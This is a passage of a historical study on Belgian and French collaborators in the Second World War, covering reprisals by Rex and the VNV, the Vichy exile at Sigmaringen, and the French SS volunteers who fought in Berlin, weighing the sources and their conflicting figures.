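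Elias had grounds for distrusting the courts. In *Het verzet gewogen*, Laplasse and Steen (2005) compiled a database of 5,862 armed attacks and acts of sabotage by the Resistance. They found that by the spring of 1942, Belgian police and magistrates were no longer willing to help suppress the Resistance. The Germans did not have enough police to suppress it alone. The claim that nobody protected the collaborators is therefore largely correct for Belgium, although the Germans punished attacks savagely when they could.

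### Rex and the Courcelles massacre

Rex was already isolated before the war. During the war, friends and relatives in French-speaking Belgium broke with collaborators, and customers avoided their shops. The historian Martin Conway, on whom Vrints draws, suggests that hostility to collaborators united very different people and gave them one of their few ways to vent their anger at the occupation.

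Attacks on Rexists increased from January 1944, according to Liberation Route, a guide to wartime sites. People wrecked their houses and circulated lists of their names. On 8 July gunmen shot Edouard Degrelle, the brother of Rex's founder, Léon Degrelle, in his pharmacy in the Ardennes town of Bouillon. TracesOfWar's *Memorial Henri Charles Bouillon* describes Edouard as a member of Rex who was not politically active, but TracesOfWar's *Execution Memorial "La Gernelle" Bouillon* says he led the local Rexists and that the Resistance targeted him after failing to reach Léon.

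The Germans responded within hours, arresting 46 people, imposing a curfew and confiscating the town's bicycles and radios. Léon Degrelle's supporters still carried out a series of reprisals. On 21 July three resisters from Bouillon died in the woods outside the town. According to the inscription on their memorial, the Gestapo was responsible, acting on Degrelle's orders. Because the Germans had responded so quickly, a lack of German protection can't explain what the Rexists did here.

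The worst reprisal came near Charleroi, an industrial city in the south. On 17 August the Resistance ambushed Oswald Englebin, the city's Rexist mayor, and killed him, his wife and his son. About 150 Rexists went to the suburb of Courcelles, burned houses, killed people and locked some twenty hostages in a cellar. They shot the hostages at dawn. The death toll for the two days is usually given as 27. The hostages included policemen, doctors, lawyers, architects and Pierre Harmignies, the dean of Charleroi, who spent the night comforting the others. Victor Matthys, Louis Collard and Joseph Pévenasse, all leaders of Rex, were among the killers. Investigators later identified 97 participants. Belgian courts tried 80 of them, and firing squads executed 27 of those on 10 November 1947.

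The Rexists would not have gone to Courcelles that night if Englebin had been alive. But nobody has established who shot him, so they could not have chosen the hostages for their part in the ambush. They mostly chose local notables. Some collaborators had long blamed such people for the attacks. In 1942 Elias, at a murdered colleague's grave, accused "so-called respectable citizens" of approving of the murder.

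Englebin's predecessor as mayor, Prosper Teughels, was also a Rexist, and the Resistance killed him in November 1942. The Germans shot hostages, but the Rexists committed no massacre on the scale of Courcelles. The provocation was similar both times, though Englebin's wife and son died with him. By August 1944 the Rexists had armed units and had lost members to Resistance attacks for nearly two more years, and the Allied armies were about two weeks from Belgium. The attacks explain the Rexists' losses and perhaps why they had armed units, but we can't tell from them how much the approaching defeat contributed to the massacre.

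### Limburg, where the VNV waited

The VNV had as much reason for revenge as Rex but took much longer to act on it. De Wever counts more than 100 VNV members killed by the Resistance during the occupation, though he warns that ordinary criminals may have killed some of them. Fifty-seven died in 1943 alone. The eastern province of Limburg suffered badly, and that October its VNV leader, Theo Brouns, complained to Elias that members had to buy guns on the black market or even from the Resistance. He wanted them to be able to fight like men, not be slaughtered "like defenceless sheep".

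In December Brouns went further and demanded that the Germans take about a hundred hostages and shoot at least as many "dangerous elements" as the VNV had lost. He threatened that VNV officials would resign if nothing was done. The Germans had already supplied 300 pistols, and they sent 150 auxiliary policemen, but they refused to take the hostages. In January 1944 Elias publicly rejected a campaign of counter-terror. To calm his audience, he falsely claimed that German police had caught 70 per cent of the murderers.

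German police arrested dozens of Partisans in Limburg in January, and the military administration reached an agreement with Belgian magistrates, who began to act against armed gangs. The killings of VNV members in the province then stopped until April, when the agreement collapsed. Brouns, who had issued ultimatums a month earlier, thanked Elias for the results. This is the best evidence that collaborators wanted revenge partly because nobody was protecting them, although it covers only a few months in one province.

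On 18 July the Resistance killed Antoon Ariën, a VNV mayor who had joined raids against the Partisans. On 7 August, 55 VNV militiamen began hunting resisters with help from the German security police. In three weeks they killed eight people and arrested 59, few of whom were Partisans. One group tried to kidnap and murder the public prosecutor in Tongeren. Five men murdered two women in revenge, for reasons unrelated to politics. Meanwhile the Resistance killed 21 people in Limburg, more than in any earlier period of the same length, so the raids did not deter it.

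Permission for reprisals seems to have mattered at least as much as the resistance's attacks. On the day Ariën died, a civilian Nazi administration replaced the military one, and Richard Jungclaus, the senior SS officer in Belgium, took over the police. Eggert Reeder, who had run the military administration, had opposed counter-terror, and De Wever points out that the VNV acted only after Reeder had lost his power. Fifty-seven deaths in 1943 had led to angry letters, but after the death of a prominent figure like Ariën, and with an SS police chief who allowed reprisals, armed squads formed within three weeks.

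The case of the Flemish SS supports this reading. Under Jungclaus's protection, Robert Verbelen led a group of its members and allies who murdered 36 people they suspected of supporting the Resistance. VNV men in Limburg complained that the SS and its allies had hardly been attacked, and thought this was because the SS took revenge and the VNV did not. These men were rivals of the SS and had a grievance, but if they were right about the number of attacks, the SS in Limburg had fewer dead to avenge than most groups in the province, even though it belonged to the movement that killed most readily.

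Attacks also drove people out of the VNV. Some of its leaders resigned after death threats, as the Partisans had intended. Others resigned because the party would not hit back, so we can't assume that only the angriest members stayed.

### Mons and the quiet north-west

If attacks caused reprisals, places with few attacks should have had few reprisals. This was broadly true in Belgium. In 1944 the homicide rate ranged from 0 to 12 per 100,000 people in the districts of the north-western provinces, and from 20 to 80 in the south-east. Vrints found no such divide before the war. Collaborators carried out their main reprisals in Wallonia, Brabant and Limburg, not in the north-west.

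The regions differed in other ways too. Collaborators in Flanders kept more of their friends and social standing. Catholic organisations there hid many young men who were avoiding labour service, while in Wallonia such men more often joined the Resistance or turned to robbery. Armed robbery was common in much the same places as political attacks, which suggests that poverty and the breakdown of order contributed to both. Vrints still thinks that the threat of attack pushed collaborators in the south-east into armed isolation, and that they used violence to hold on as a besieged minority. That seems plausible to me on his evidence, but the geographical pattern alone cannot prove it.

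The danger to collaborators was real in the judicial district of Mons, a mining and industrial area west of Charleroi. In *Le tribut des temps troubles*, Thiry (2015) went through the prosecutor's files and found 228 victims of homicides attributed to the Resistance between April 1943 and November 1944. The total includes some deaths after the liberation and 19 doubtful cases, but it is more than a quarter of De Jonghe's estimate of 850 for the whole country, so either Mons was exceptionally violent or his estimate is too low.

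Nearly 40 per cent of the victims in Mons were women, so a Rexist there had reason to fear for his wife. Rexist militias were terrorising the area around La Louvière at the same time, and the preface to Thiry's book describes police and magistrates caught between the two sides as deadly reprisals escalated. The files also show that private interests were mixed with patriotic ones, so some of the deaths that Rexists avenged may have had little to do with the Resistance.

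### The choice of victims

Attacks by the resistance explain a good deal about when and where collaborators killed, and they probably made ordinary members more willing to take part. They explain much less about whom collaborators killed, partly because some had identified their enemies before the attacks began. Staf De Clercq, then leader of the VNV, told his district leaders in November 1940 that any friend of England was an enemy and that the party would fight such enemies to the utmost. At that time, anti-German activity in Belgium consisted mostly of leaflets and rumours.

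In March 1942 the VNV's secretary in Limburg asked for the name, address, job and family situation of every anti-German activist in the province, so that the party could render them harmless "at the right moment". The Resistance had not yet killed a VNV member for political reasons. De Wever acknowledges that the Partisans' threats may have prompted the order, but it covered people who had done nothing more than hold opinions the party opposed.

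After the war Elias blamed the Resistance for the VNV's loyalty to Germany. He wrote that the party had been trying to get out of collaboration, and that the Resistance's murders made it rely on the Germans again. De Wever rejects this because he finds that the supposed withdrawal never took place. Elias also wanted a strong, armed VNV that could overpower the Resistance if the Germans left, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was looking for a way out.

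The reprisal argument can't explain the murders of Jews. A man who wants revenge and can't find the gunmen may attack whoever is within reach, which could explain some of the deaths at Courcelles. But it doesn't explain why all seven victims at Rillieux were Jewish, or why the killers at Saint-Amand sought out Jewish families in particular. Vichy and the Germans had been registering, arresting and deporting Jews since before the Milice existed. The retired milicien who listed the Jews of Tarn-et-Garonne didn't need a comrade's death to prompt him, because he was continuing that persecution.

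## The French exiles at Sigmaringen

In mid-August 1944, as Allied armies advanced from Normandy and Provence, the collaborators who had spent the summer hunting resisters had a few days to decide where to go. Several thousand fled to Germany. This put them out of reach of the Resistance and the French courts for a while, but it did not commit them to fighting for Germany or gain them anything from the Allies. The most prominent ended up at Sigmaringen, a small town on the Danube in south-west Germany, where the remains of the Vichy government stayed until April 1945.

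### Leaving France

Some collaborators tried to change sides first. Joseph Darnand made indirect approaches to the Resistance that summer, Berrardelli reports, and Milice leaders in three south-western departments explored deals of their own. These efforts all failed, although ordinary members could still join the Resistance individually. In Tarbes, near the Pyrenees, the local Milice chief, Colonel Airaud, offered to surrender to a Resistance unit run by army officers, hoping for an arrangement between soldiers. The unit's commander considered taking the miliciens into his ranks, but other resisters were outraged and he had to hand them over. A military tribunal tried 31 miliciens from the department, and 12 of them, including Airaud, were dead by the end of October.

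Those who were afraid to stay could hide or join the retreat. Darnand planned to send the families ahead to Lyon so that the men would have a reason to follow. On 18 August the Milice left Toulouse in a column several kilometres long, which Allied aircraft bombed and strafed on its way north. Berrardelli traced 533 people who set out with it, of whom 171 slipped away during the journey. One of them, Jean Darvoy, had worked for the Milice's intelligence branch and helped arrest two resisters, one of whom died under interrogation. Darvoy left the convoy, joined the Resistance at Montpellier and fought in the French army until the end of the war. The gendarmes found him in October 1945, and a court sentenced him to seven years' forced labour.

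The 362 who reached Germany had passed up several chances to drop out, but they weren't necessarily keener on Germany than those who did. Most of the men belonged to the full-time Franc-Garde and so had more to fear from their neighbours than part-time members did. Many had brought wives, children or parents. Berrardelli thinks they were all fleeing local people's revenge.

Philippe Pétain and Pierre Laval went to Sigmaringen against their will. According to Becker's *Die Trikolore vor Schloß Sigmaringen*, a study based on local archives, both men spent August looking for contacts with the Resistance, de Gaulle and the Allies that might save them politically. On 17 August the German government ordered its ambassador, Otto Abetz, to move them to Belfort whether they agreed or not. Pétain gave in only after the Germans threatened to bomb Vichy. From then on both men regarded themselves as prisoners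 and stopped governing, though neither would resign.

In early September the Germans moved them on to Sigmaringen, where the Gestapo had evicted the Hohenzollern family from its castle. Most accounts date Pétain's arrival to 8 September. Becker thinks this is too early, because the castle's owner only reached his place of internment on the 9th.

### The size of the colony

The best available estimate of the French colony at Sigmaringen is around 2,000 people. Watts (1999), in *The Ghosts of Sigmaringen*, puts the number of exiled collaborators at some 2,000, and HistoryNet gives the same figure for late September 1944, in a town of about 5,000. Both draw on the historian Henry Rousso, so they may be repeating a single estimate. Lower figures of about 1,000 seem to cover those who arrived with the government in early September, while figures as high as 6,000 include soldiers, prisoners of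 war and forced labourers. A list from September names 38 French people living in the castle, and the local authorities counted 80 by early November. The rest of the colony lived in the town.

There was a larger group of French exiles elsewhere in Germany. By Berrardelli's account, nearly 5,000 men, women and children of the Milice crossed the Rhine on 22 September, and only about 500 of them were stationed at Sigmaringen. The armed men, some 3,500, went to Ulm. Between 700 and 1,000 people who could neither fight nor work went to a camp at Heuberg, and more than 1,200 women and children lived in another at Siessen. HistoryNet says Darnand had 10,000 militiamen at Ulm, but that is about twice Berrardelli's figure for the whole Milice exodus.

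Conditions depended on rank. Pétain had a floor of the castle and six times the normal food ration, while people in the town lived on potatoes and cabbage. Milice families were often worse off, and the men could do little to help them because the Germans had scattered the families across Germany.

### A government without a country

With Pétain and Laval refusing to act, the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, pushed for a substitute government. It called itself the Governmental Commission for the Defence of National Interests and had five leading members:

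- Fernand de Brinon, Vichy's representative to the Germans in Paris, was president.
- Darnand was responsible for the Milice and the French volunteers in German uniform.
- Marcel Déat, the leader of the RNP, looked after French workers in Germany.
- Jean Luchaire, a newspaper owner who had grown rich under the occupation, ran propaganda.
- General Eugène Bridoux was in charge of matters concerning French prisoners of war.

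Several other Vichy ministers, including the education minister, Abel Bonnard, followed Pétain's example and did no work. Becker calls them the "sleeping" ministers. They lived in the same castle as the active ones.

The Germans declared the castle French territory, and from 17 September miliciens in blue uniforms stood guard there under a French flag. Germany and Japan had embassies in the town, and Mussolini's remaining state in northern Italy had a consul. Rousso, whose *Un Château en Allemagne* (1980) is the main history of the exile, observed that the Germans never neglected appearances because they knew their effect on the exiles.

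Only Pétain could have made the commission look legitimate, and he refused to do so. Brinon got him to sign a statement that he had no objection to Brinon's work for interned French civilians, then presented it as an endorsement. Pétain was furious. The first issue of the exiles' daily paper, *La France*, published on 26 October, carried a portrait of Pétain with a warm dedication to Brinon as his faithful interpreter. Watts points out that Pétain had written the dedication in November 1941.

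The commission had very little to govern. About two million French people were in Germany as prisoners or workers, but neither they nor many of the exiled collaborators accepted that it represented the real France. Becker concludes that its members mainly dined, talked and intrigued. Luchaire had a staff of more than 200 and later told a court that 15 would have been enough.

His radio station, *Ici la France*, began broadcasting on 1 November, according to Radio TSF's *This Is France !*, although Becker dates its start to the 9th. It was on air for an hour and a half each evening on the Bordeaux transmitter's old wavelength, but few people listened. It filled much of the time with records and had a regular programme about the Milice. The news bulletins carried promises of wonder weapons and emphasised any bad news from France.

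The propaganda was feeble, but it still supported Germany. *La France* praised the Milice, attacked Jews and predicted a German victory. On 5 November it ran an article describing Auschwitz as a model camp where French workers laboured joyfully and had enjoyed a haunted house at a recent fair. Watts thinks the text may have come from a German press release. Luchaire's staff still chose to print it, although Bonnard's example at the time showed that a man could live in the castle and do nothing.

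### Doriot's last months

Jacques Doriot, leader of the PPF, wanted to lead the exiles himself and refused to live at Sigmaringen. He first stayed with a Nazi regional chief near the French border. That autumn the German Foreign Office gave him the castle on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance. *Flecken auf der Blumeninsel Mainau?* (Klöckler, Burchardt and Engelsing, 2014) estimates that 120 to 150 people lived there with him.

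Brinon had achieved so little that the Germans soon shifted their support to Doriot. The SS security service proposed a committee that would unite all the collaborationist groups and organise resistance to de Gaulle inside France. On 23 November Ribbentrop had Pétain's doctor and confidant, Bernard Ménétrel, arrested, probably because he hoped Pétain would be easier to persuade without Ménétrel. Abetz, who opposed a Doriot government, lost his post soon afterwards. In January the Germans moved Laval and the sleeping ministers to a smaller castle at Wilflingen, about 15 kilometres away.

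Doriot announced his Committee of French Liberation on 6 January 1945. He used his own station, Radio Patrie, to call on the French to fight beside Hitler for a united Europe without communists or Jews. He hoped to recruit the French prisoners in Germany, by force if necessary, and lead them back to France while parachuted miliciens fought as guerrillas behind the Allied lines.

Only the parachuting happened, and on a tiny scale. Berrardelli finds that between 300 and 400 miliciens passed through special schools for clandestine work and that about 80 parachuted into France. Most were in Allied or French custody within days. Doriot's party had trained hundreds of men in espionage and prepared about a thousand caches of sabotage equipment.

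On 22 February Doriot set out for Sigmaringen to seal an alliance with Brinon, but a low-flying aircraft fired on his car and killed him. Most accounts blame Allied planes, though some historians have suspected the Gestapo. Arnulf Moser, who studied Doriot's months on the island of Mainau for *Das französische Befreiungskomitee auf der Insel Mainau* (1980), could not settle the question. Heimsoeth, reviewing the book, describes Doriot's funeral on 25 February as the burial of collaboration itself. This is a fair judgement on the politics, since nobody else had both German backing and a following, but a few hundred Frenchmen were still fighting for Germany two months later.

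### What the exiles expected

The exiles got both sides' accounts of the war. They read the German version in *La France*, and in the evenings, after their own station had gone off the air, they listened to Radio Paris, which the Allies now controlled. On 9 November they heard that a firing squad had shot the journalist Georges Suarez for his wartime writing. Two weeks later the Allies took Strasbourg.

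The German attack in the Ardennes, which began on 16 December, was the last event that gave the exiles a real reason to hope. According to HistoryNet, hopes soared at Sigmaringen for a few weeks. A milicien who thought in December that he might be home by spring was wrong but not necessarily deluded, because the Germans had surprised the Allies and driven deep into their lines. The offensive had stalled by the time Doriot launched his committee in January. The plan for the committee dated from the autumn, so he was probably going ahead with it despite the news.

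After that, anyone who still expected to win had to count on secret weapons or a split among the Allies. Another writer, Robert Brasillach, was executed by firing squad on 6 February, and Doriot died later that month. HistoryNet reports that most exiles were already privately planning to escape.

Yet the official line did not change. On 12 March *La France* printed a declaration by Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, that the German army would never surrender. Watts finds it hard to believe that the editors or their readers took this seriously. On the same day Darnand was at Gardone in northern Italy, offering the Germans a battalion of about 500 miliciens to fight Italian partisans. Many of them were over fifty or under twenty, because the SS had already taken most of the others. The battalion ended up keeping order in an Alpine valley.

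The best evidence of what ordinary miliciens believed comes from a village priest named Neuburger. About 80 of them lived in the castle at Wilflingen from late November until January, when the Germans needed it for Laval, and he saw them often because they were keen churchgoers. In his parish chronicle, which Becker quotes, Neuburger wrote that the men still spoke of a victory for Hitler, but seemed to fear the opposite in their hearts and not want to believe it. This is one man's impression of one group, but he was writing for his parish records and had no reason to help or harm the miliciens, so he is a better witness than almost anyone who testified later at a trial.

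American troops crossed the Rhine in March, and around Easter the French exiles began to leave Sigmaringen for the south. Laval left Wilflingen on 20 April. The Germans collected Pétain at four the next morning, and the last issue of *La France* came out the same day. French troops entered the town unopposed on 22 April and hoisted the tricolour over the castle again.

### How the leaders ended

| Exile | Role in exile | What happened |
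|---|---|---|
| Pétain | Refused to govern | Gave himself up on 24 April 1945; de Gaulle commuted his death sentence; died a prisoner in 1951 |
| Laval | Refused to govern | Flew to Spain, which sent him back; firing squad, 15 October 1945 |
| Darnand | Commission member | British forces captured him in northern Italy in June 1945; firing squad, 10 October 1945 |
| Luchaire | Commission member | Firing squad, 22 February 1946 |
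| Brinon | President of the commission | Firing squad, April 1947 |
| Déat | Commission member | Hid in a monastery near Turin under a false name; died in 1955 |
| Bridoux | Commission member | American forces arrested him in 1945 and returned him to France; escaped from custody in 1947 and fled to Spain; died in 1955 |
| Bonnard | Refused to govern | Received asylum in Spain |

HistoryNet names only Déat and Bonnard as the leading exiles who escaped execution by hiding abroad. It omits Bridoux, who died in June 1955 according to TracesOfWar's *Governmental Commission of Sigmaringen (1944-1945)*.

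For men this well known, a successful escape did more to save them than seven months of inactivity in exile. Refusing to serve did not save Laval. He had spent his mornings in the castle preparing his defence, but the court judged him mainly on what he had done in France. Pétain's refusal may have helped him a little. Klünemann (2016), in *Nur eine tragikomische Episode?*, connects it with his reprieve, while HistoryNet attributes the reprieve to his age and his record in the First World War. Déat and Bridoux governed willingly, yet both lived until 1955, Déat because nobody caught him and Bridoux because he escaped from the Paris military hospital where the French were holding him.

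### Flight as evidence of motive

From September to March, an exile who expected Germany to win and one who only wanted to avoid a firing squad had much the same reasons to stay at Sigmaringen. Both needed German food and shelter, and neither could go home. Professing faith in victory was easy, and doubting it aloud could be risky in a town full of German police. We therefore can't infer much about a man's convictions from knowing that he spent the winter there and professed faith in victory.

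The exiles' later accounts are no more reliable. French courts treated flight to Sigmaringen as a further act of treason, so anyone on trial had a reason to make the place sound ridiculous. Luchaire's lawyer asked the court whether it could take such an "operetta" seriously. The novelist Louis-Ferdinand Céline, who had worked as a doctor in the colony and left for Denmark in March 1945, used the same image in his 1957 novel *Castle to Castle*. Watts reads the book as partly Céline's defence of himself, and Klünemann notes that Céline said he wrote it because he needed money. As a comic novel by a convicted collaborator, it shouldn't be used as a record of what the exiles believed.

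The image has persisted anyway. Rousso himself compared the exile to a Viennese operetta directed by Abetz. Watts objects that historians who write this way are unintentionally repeating an argument that the accused invented. Klünemann argues that the exile preserved Vichy's antisemitism, hatred of the republic and longing for a strong state in concentrated form. He is right about Luchaire's newspaper and Doriot's broadcasts, but his description fits the leaders better than it fits someone like a milicien's mother in the camp at Siessen.

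Choices that required some sacrifice are better evidence of the exiles' motives. When Darnand asked his men in October to volunteer for the SS, very few did so until their chiefs pressured them, which suggests that most had come to Germany for safety. Doriot was still building a movement in late February, when he could have been arranging his escape. Darnand's trip to Italy is harder to interpret, because he was offering to fight for Germany weeks before its defeat but was also moving south, as other exiles would soon do to save themselves.

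The case of Maurice Frochot, a 37-year-old engineer, is even harder to interpret. In Germany he chose the Milice's school for secret agents over the SS, and there he learned to exploit quarrels between Resistance groups and political parties. When the school closed at the end of April 1945, he received money and false papers in the name of Émile Guillermit. He walked back to France, telling American patrols that he was a French worker on his way home, and reached Paris in June. In August the police arrested him near the Spanish border. Berrardelli, who has read his court file, cannot tell whether he was escaping from French justice or going to join other miliciens in Spain.

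## The French SS volunteers in Berlin and how few they were

While Darnand and Doriot competed for German backing in southern Germany, the SS was gathering most of the Frenchmen who still carried arms for Germany into a single unit named after Charlemagne. In late April 1945 between 300 and 350 of them went to Berlin, and some were still fighting near Hitler's bunker hours before the city surrendered on 2 May. Soviet artillery, German transfer orders and a shortage of lorries affected who reached Berlin more than the men's own choices did, so dividing their number by the thousands who had joined would not give a loyalty rate.

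### How the SS put the unit together

In the spring of 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, won the right to absorb all the foreigners serving in the German armed forces. The LVF, the French legion on the Eastern Front, therefore ceased to exist on 23 July, and its men became SS soldiers. The legion had fought badly outside Moscow in 1941, and the German army then used it against partisans behind the front, where it carried out many massacres. Its commander, the French general Edgar Puaud, brought his men over after Himmler promised that they would not have to swear a new oath.

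The French SS brigade, which had been recruiting since 1943, was already badly depleted. In August 1944 it sent a battalion of about 1,000 men to Galicia, in what is now southern Poland, to slow the Soviet advance. Between 97 and 137 of them died, depending on the count, and about 660 more were wounded. Within three weeks barely 210 men were left.

From September the SS merged these survivors with the legion at a training ground in West Prussia. It added French drivers from the National Socialist Motor Corps and Frenchmen from the German navy. On 5 November the miliciens arrived from Ulm, still in French uniform and hoping to fight in the west to win back France. The SS gave them German uniforms, split them between two regiments and later sent them east.

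The usual figures for February 1945 add up to 7,340 men.

| Where the men came from | Number | Share | How they came to be in the SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milice | 2,500 | 34% | Fled to Germany, then enlisted, often under pressure from their chiefs |
| Motor corps | 2,000 | 27% | Transferred from transport duties |
| LVF | 1,200 | 16% | Transferred from the German army |
| Earlier French SS brigade | 1,000 | 14% | Joined the SS directly, from 1943 |
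| Navy | 640 | 9% | Transferred from the German navy |

Only about one man in seven had joined the SS directly. Even in that group, some had enlisted to avoid prison or labour service.

The total of 7,340 is uncertain, since another count puts the brigade at only about 4,500 men in January. The motor corps and navy men may account for the difference, because the table's total without them is 4,700. That could be a coincidence, but any percentage of 7,340 is only a rough figure.

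Léon Degrelle, who led the Belgian SS men from Wallonia, wrote at the end of 1944 that 30 per cent of the French unit followed Doriot, 30 per cent followed Darnand, and 40 per cent were for nobody and against everyone. Degrelle was a propagandist and his round numbers are obviously guesses, but he had no reason to make an allied unit sound less committed than it was.

### The men the officers removed

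In September 1944 Himmler put Gustav Krukenberg, a German SS officer who had lived in Paris and spoke fluent French, in charge of inspecting the French units. Krukenberg had orders to get rid of unsuitable men. Puaud told his officers to name them, and in October they sent in two lists. On 14 October the SS took 109 of the men to Stutthof, a concentration camp near Danzig, and on 30 October it took another 75.

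The officers gave reasons for listing 187 men, sometimes several for the same man. More than 40 had gone absent or otherwise broken the rules, 24 already faced charges and 16 had criminal records. Only 16 were listed because they did not want to serve in the SS. The officers also listed eight alleged communists, six homosexuals, three men they believed to be Jewish and a dark-skinned former legionnaire from Martinique.

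Puaud's officers, like the Milice chiefs behind the forged letters in Toulouse, were deciding who stayed, but they didn't remove men only for lack of commitment. A thief who believed in Hitler could end up in Stutthof, as could a man who had refused to join the SS.

At Stutthof the new arrivals told other prisoners that they were there for refusing to fight on the Western Front, but the SS had never planned to send the unit to that front. Most of the men on the lists had done nothing so creditable, and in a camp full of Germany's enemies they had an obvious motive to claim that they had.

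Both regimental commanders left the brigade without going to a camp. Jean Bridoux, the son of the exile minister Eugène Bridoux, unexpectedly quit at the end of 1944. Paul Gamory-Dubourdeau, who had led the earlier SS brigade, moved to a desk job at SS headquarters. He had not changed sides, but a list of the men who fought in Berlin would not include him.

### The retreat through Pomerania

On 10 February 1945 Himmler made the brigade a division, although it was far too small to be one. A week later it began leaving by train for Hammerstein in Pomerania, on the Baltic side of the Eastern Front. Soviet troops attacked while units were still arriving. Within a few days the division had lost 500 dead and 1,000 missing.

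By 4 March the remaining men were nearly surrounded at Körlin. Krukenberg divided them into three columns and ordered them to break out one behind another during the night. Krukenberg and about 1,000 men escaped in the leading column, under Henri Fenet. Soviet forces destroyed the other two columns, and Puaud disappeared.

Hans Robert Jauss, a 23-year-old German officer on Krukenberg's staff who later became a famous literary scholar, blamed Krukenberg for the disaster. He wrote in 1995 that he had proposed breaking out in four groups side by side, and that the leading column had escaped without caring about the others. The two men detested each other, so his account of Krukenberg's motives deserves little trust. Still, a Frenchman's chance of being alive in April clearly depended much more on which column he had marched in than on his convictions.

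The survivors reached Neustrelitz, about 100 kilometres north of Berlin, in the second half of March. Estimates of their number range from 700 to 1,100, or 10 to 15 per cent of the division's strength in February. Very few of the rest of the division had left by choice.

### The offer to leave combat duty

In early April Krukenberg let men who had lost the will to fight transfer to a construction battalion. The offer is useful evidence about commitment because it let the men stop fighting without deserting. About 400 accepted, but accounts differ on how many refused. In the most common version, 300 to 350 of about 700 survivors chose to fight on. Jewish Virtual Library's *The SS (Schutzstaffel)* gives 1,100 survivors, of whom about 700 remained.

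| | Common version | Jewish Virtual Library |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in early April | about 700 | 1,100 |
| Moved to construction work | about 400 | 400 |
| Stayed in combat duty | 300 to 350 | about 700 |
| Share who stopped fighting | about 57% | 36% |

Events later that month fit the higher figures better. On the night of 23 April German headquarters ordered Krukenberg to bring his men to Berlin, and he asked for volunteers. Most of the men reportedly wanted to go, but he and Fenet took only as many as their lorries could carry. If only 300 to 350 men had stayed, the lorries could have carried them all, whereas if 700 had stayed, about half would have been left without transport. So the share who stopped fighting was probably closer to 36 per cent than to 57, though this inference combines accounts that may each be wrong.

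Either way, a large minority or a small majority of these survivors stopped fighting when allowed to, even though they were supposed to be the fanatics and at least one earlier selection had removed reluctant men. But the 400 did not defect or help the Allies. They kept working for the German side, which in April 1945 probably meant digging defences.

### Berlin

As the French volunteers assembled near Neustrelitz on their way to fight in Berlin, their officers recognised Himmler, the head of the SS, in a black Mercedes. He drove past without stopping. He had just offered to surrender to the Western Allies through a Swedish diplomat, Count Folke Bernadotte.

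They reached Berlin at about ten in the evening on 24 April, after a long detour around the Soviet spearheads. The next day Krukenberg took command of a sector in the south-east of the city and of what remained of the SS division Nordland, to which his Frenchmen now belonged. On 26 April the Frenchmen joined a counterattack in the district of Neukölln and ran into an ambush. They lost about half of the men they had there on that first day.

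The rest fell back towards the government quarter, where Krukenberg ran his headquarters from an underground railway carriage. By the time Hitler killed himself on 30 April, the French made up a large part of the force around his bunker, alongside Germans, Scandinavians, Latvians and a few Spaniards. On the night of 1 May Krukenberg told the survivors to split into small groups and try to escape. Most of the remaining French, about thirty men, surrendered to Soviet troops near the Potsdam railway station.

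On 2 May, the day Berlin surrendered, other members of the division, who had not gone there, gave themselves up to the British in Mecklenburg, to the north-west. Staying out of Berlin probably saved many of their lives. Whether a man got a place on a lorry to the city could decide whether he was dead, a Soviet prisoner or a British prisoner that evening. Surrendering to the Western Allies was not always safe, and French troops shot twelve French SS prisoners that month.

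### Tank counts and veterans' stories

Popular accounts report that the defenders had destroyed 108 Soviet tanks in the centre or south-east of Berlin by 28 April, and that the French accounted for about half, or around 54. The itemised claims for Fenet's men total 35, with 14 tanks in Neukölln and 21 more by the evening of 30 April. The list may omit some successes, or somebody may have inflated the larger figure.

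Academic work gives no reason to think the unit was exceptional. *A European Anabasis*, Estes's study of western European volunteers in the German forces, counts the French of the Charlemagne division among the ill-trained contingents. Estes rates as best the foreign units that German officers trained and led as parts of larger SS formations. The tank claims could still be true. A man with a Panzerfaust, a cheap single-shot anti-tank weapon, could destroy a tank from a cellar window without much training, and Soviet tanks in narrow streets were easy to ambush. But checking the claims would require Soviet loss records for the same streets and days. Even estimates of the number of Frenchmen in the battle vary, from about 100 to 400.

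The larger problem is that the men themselves and their admirers wrote much of what exists about them. The introduction to *A European Anabasis* singles out a book by the former SS general Felix Steiner, which exaggerated the number of volunteers and presented the SS as a European army against communism, a kind of forerunner of NATO. Estes regards this as a myth and complains that it is gaining new followers.

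The same testimony can also appear in several books and look like independent confirmation. In 1952 Fenet and another French veteran, Robert Soulat, wrote a private account in which the SS volunteers thought of all Europe as their homeland and felt almost superior to the legionnaires and miliciens. The popular author Jean Mabire later reused parts of it nearly word for word. Krukenberg read one of Mabire's manuscripts before publication and praised its objectivity. A scene that appears in all three sources therefore comes from one or two witnesses who agreed with each other.

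Peter Schöttler found in *Dreierlei Kollaboration*, a 2012 article on Krukenberg's career, that the division's supposed coat of arms dates from 1967. Schöttler is Krukenberg's grandson, but he does not defend him. He points out that in the 1960s Krukenberg gave many lectures on Franco-German friendship and Christian Europe in which he said nothing about the years from 1933 to 1945.

The veterans' books also barely mention Stutthof. Krukenberg claimed that Puaud had sent men there without authority and that he had them brought back the next day. The camp's records contradict him. They show that 60 of the 109 men in the first transport received prisoner numbers and that one died there in January 1945. The story of a brotherhood of European volunteers is hard to reconcile with French officers handing their own men to a concentration camp.

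*For Europe Revisited* (Forbes, 2022), the fifth edition of a book Forbes first self-published in 2000, is very detailed but uncritical. Websites for enthusiasts are worse. *33. Waffen-Grenadier-Division der SS Charlemagne (französische Nr. 1)* (Laurent, 2010) puts more than 7,000 men at the Wildflecken training camp in October 1944, before the miliciens had arrived. Jewish Virtual Library, which is not a fan site, reports that the survivors of the fighting in Pomerania sailed to Denmark, but Krukenberg wrote that they escaped along the coast through the port of Swinemünde. Small errors like these matter because the figures for the April offer come from the same kind of secondary account.

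### Other western European volunteers

The French were a small part of a much larger movement. Estes puts the number of western Europeans who fought the Soviet Union in German service at about 100,000, two-thirds of them from Spain and the Netherlands. The Spaniards mostly served in the German army. For the Waffen-SS, Christensen, Poulsen and Smith (2023), in *Germanic and Western European Volunteers in the Waffen-SS*, count between 45,000 and 50,000 volunteers from the peoples that the Nazis called Germanic:

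- 23,000 to 25,000 Dutch
- about 10,000 Flemings
- about 6,000 Danes
- about 6,000 Norwegians

The Netherlands had roughly nine million people, so between two and three in every thousand joined the Waffen-SS. The French rate was about one in five thousand, even if we count everyone who passed through the Charlemagne division as a volunteer. This doesn't necessarily mean the French were that much less willing, because the SS had recruited the Dutch as a fellow Germanic people since early in the war but admitted no French unit until July 1943, and Germany did not want a strong French armed force.
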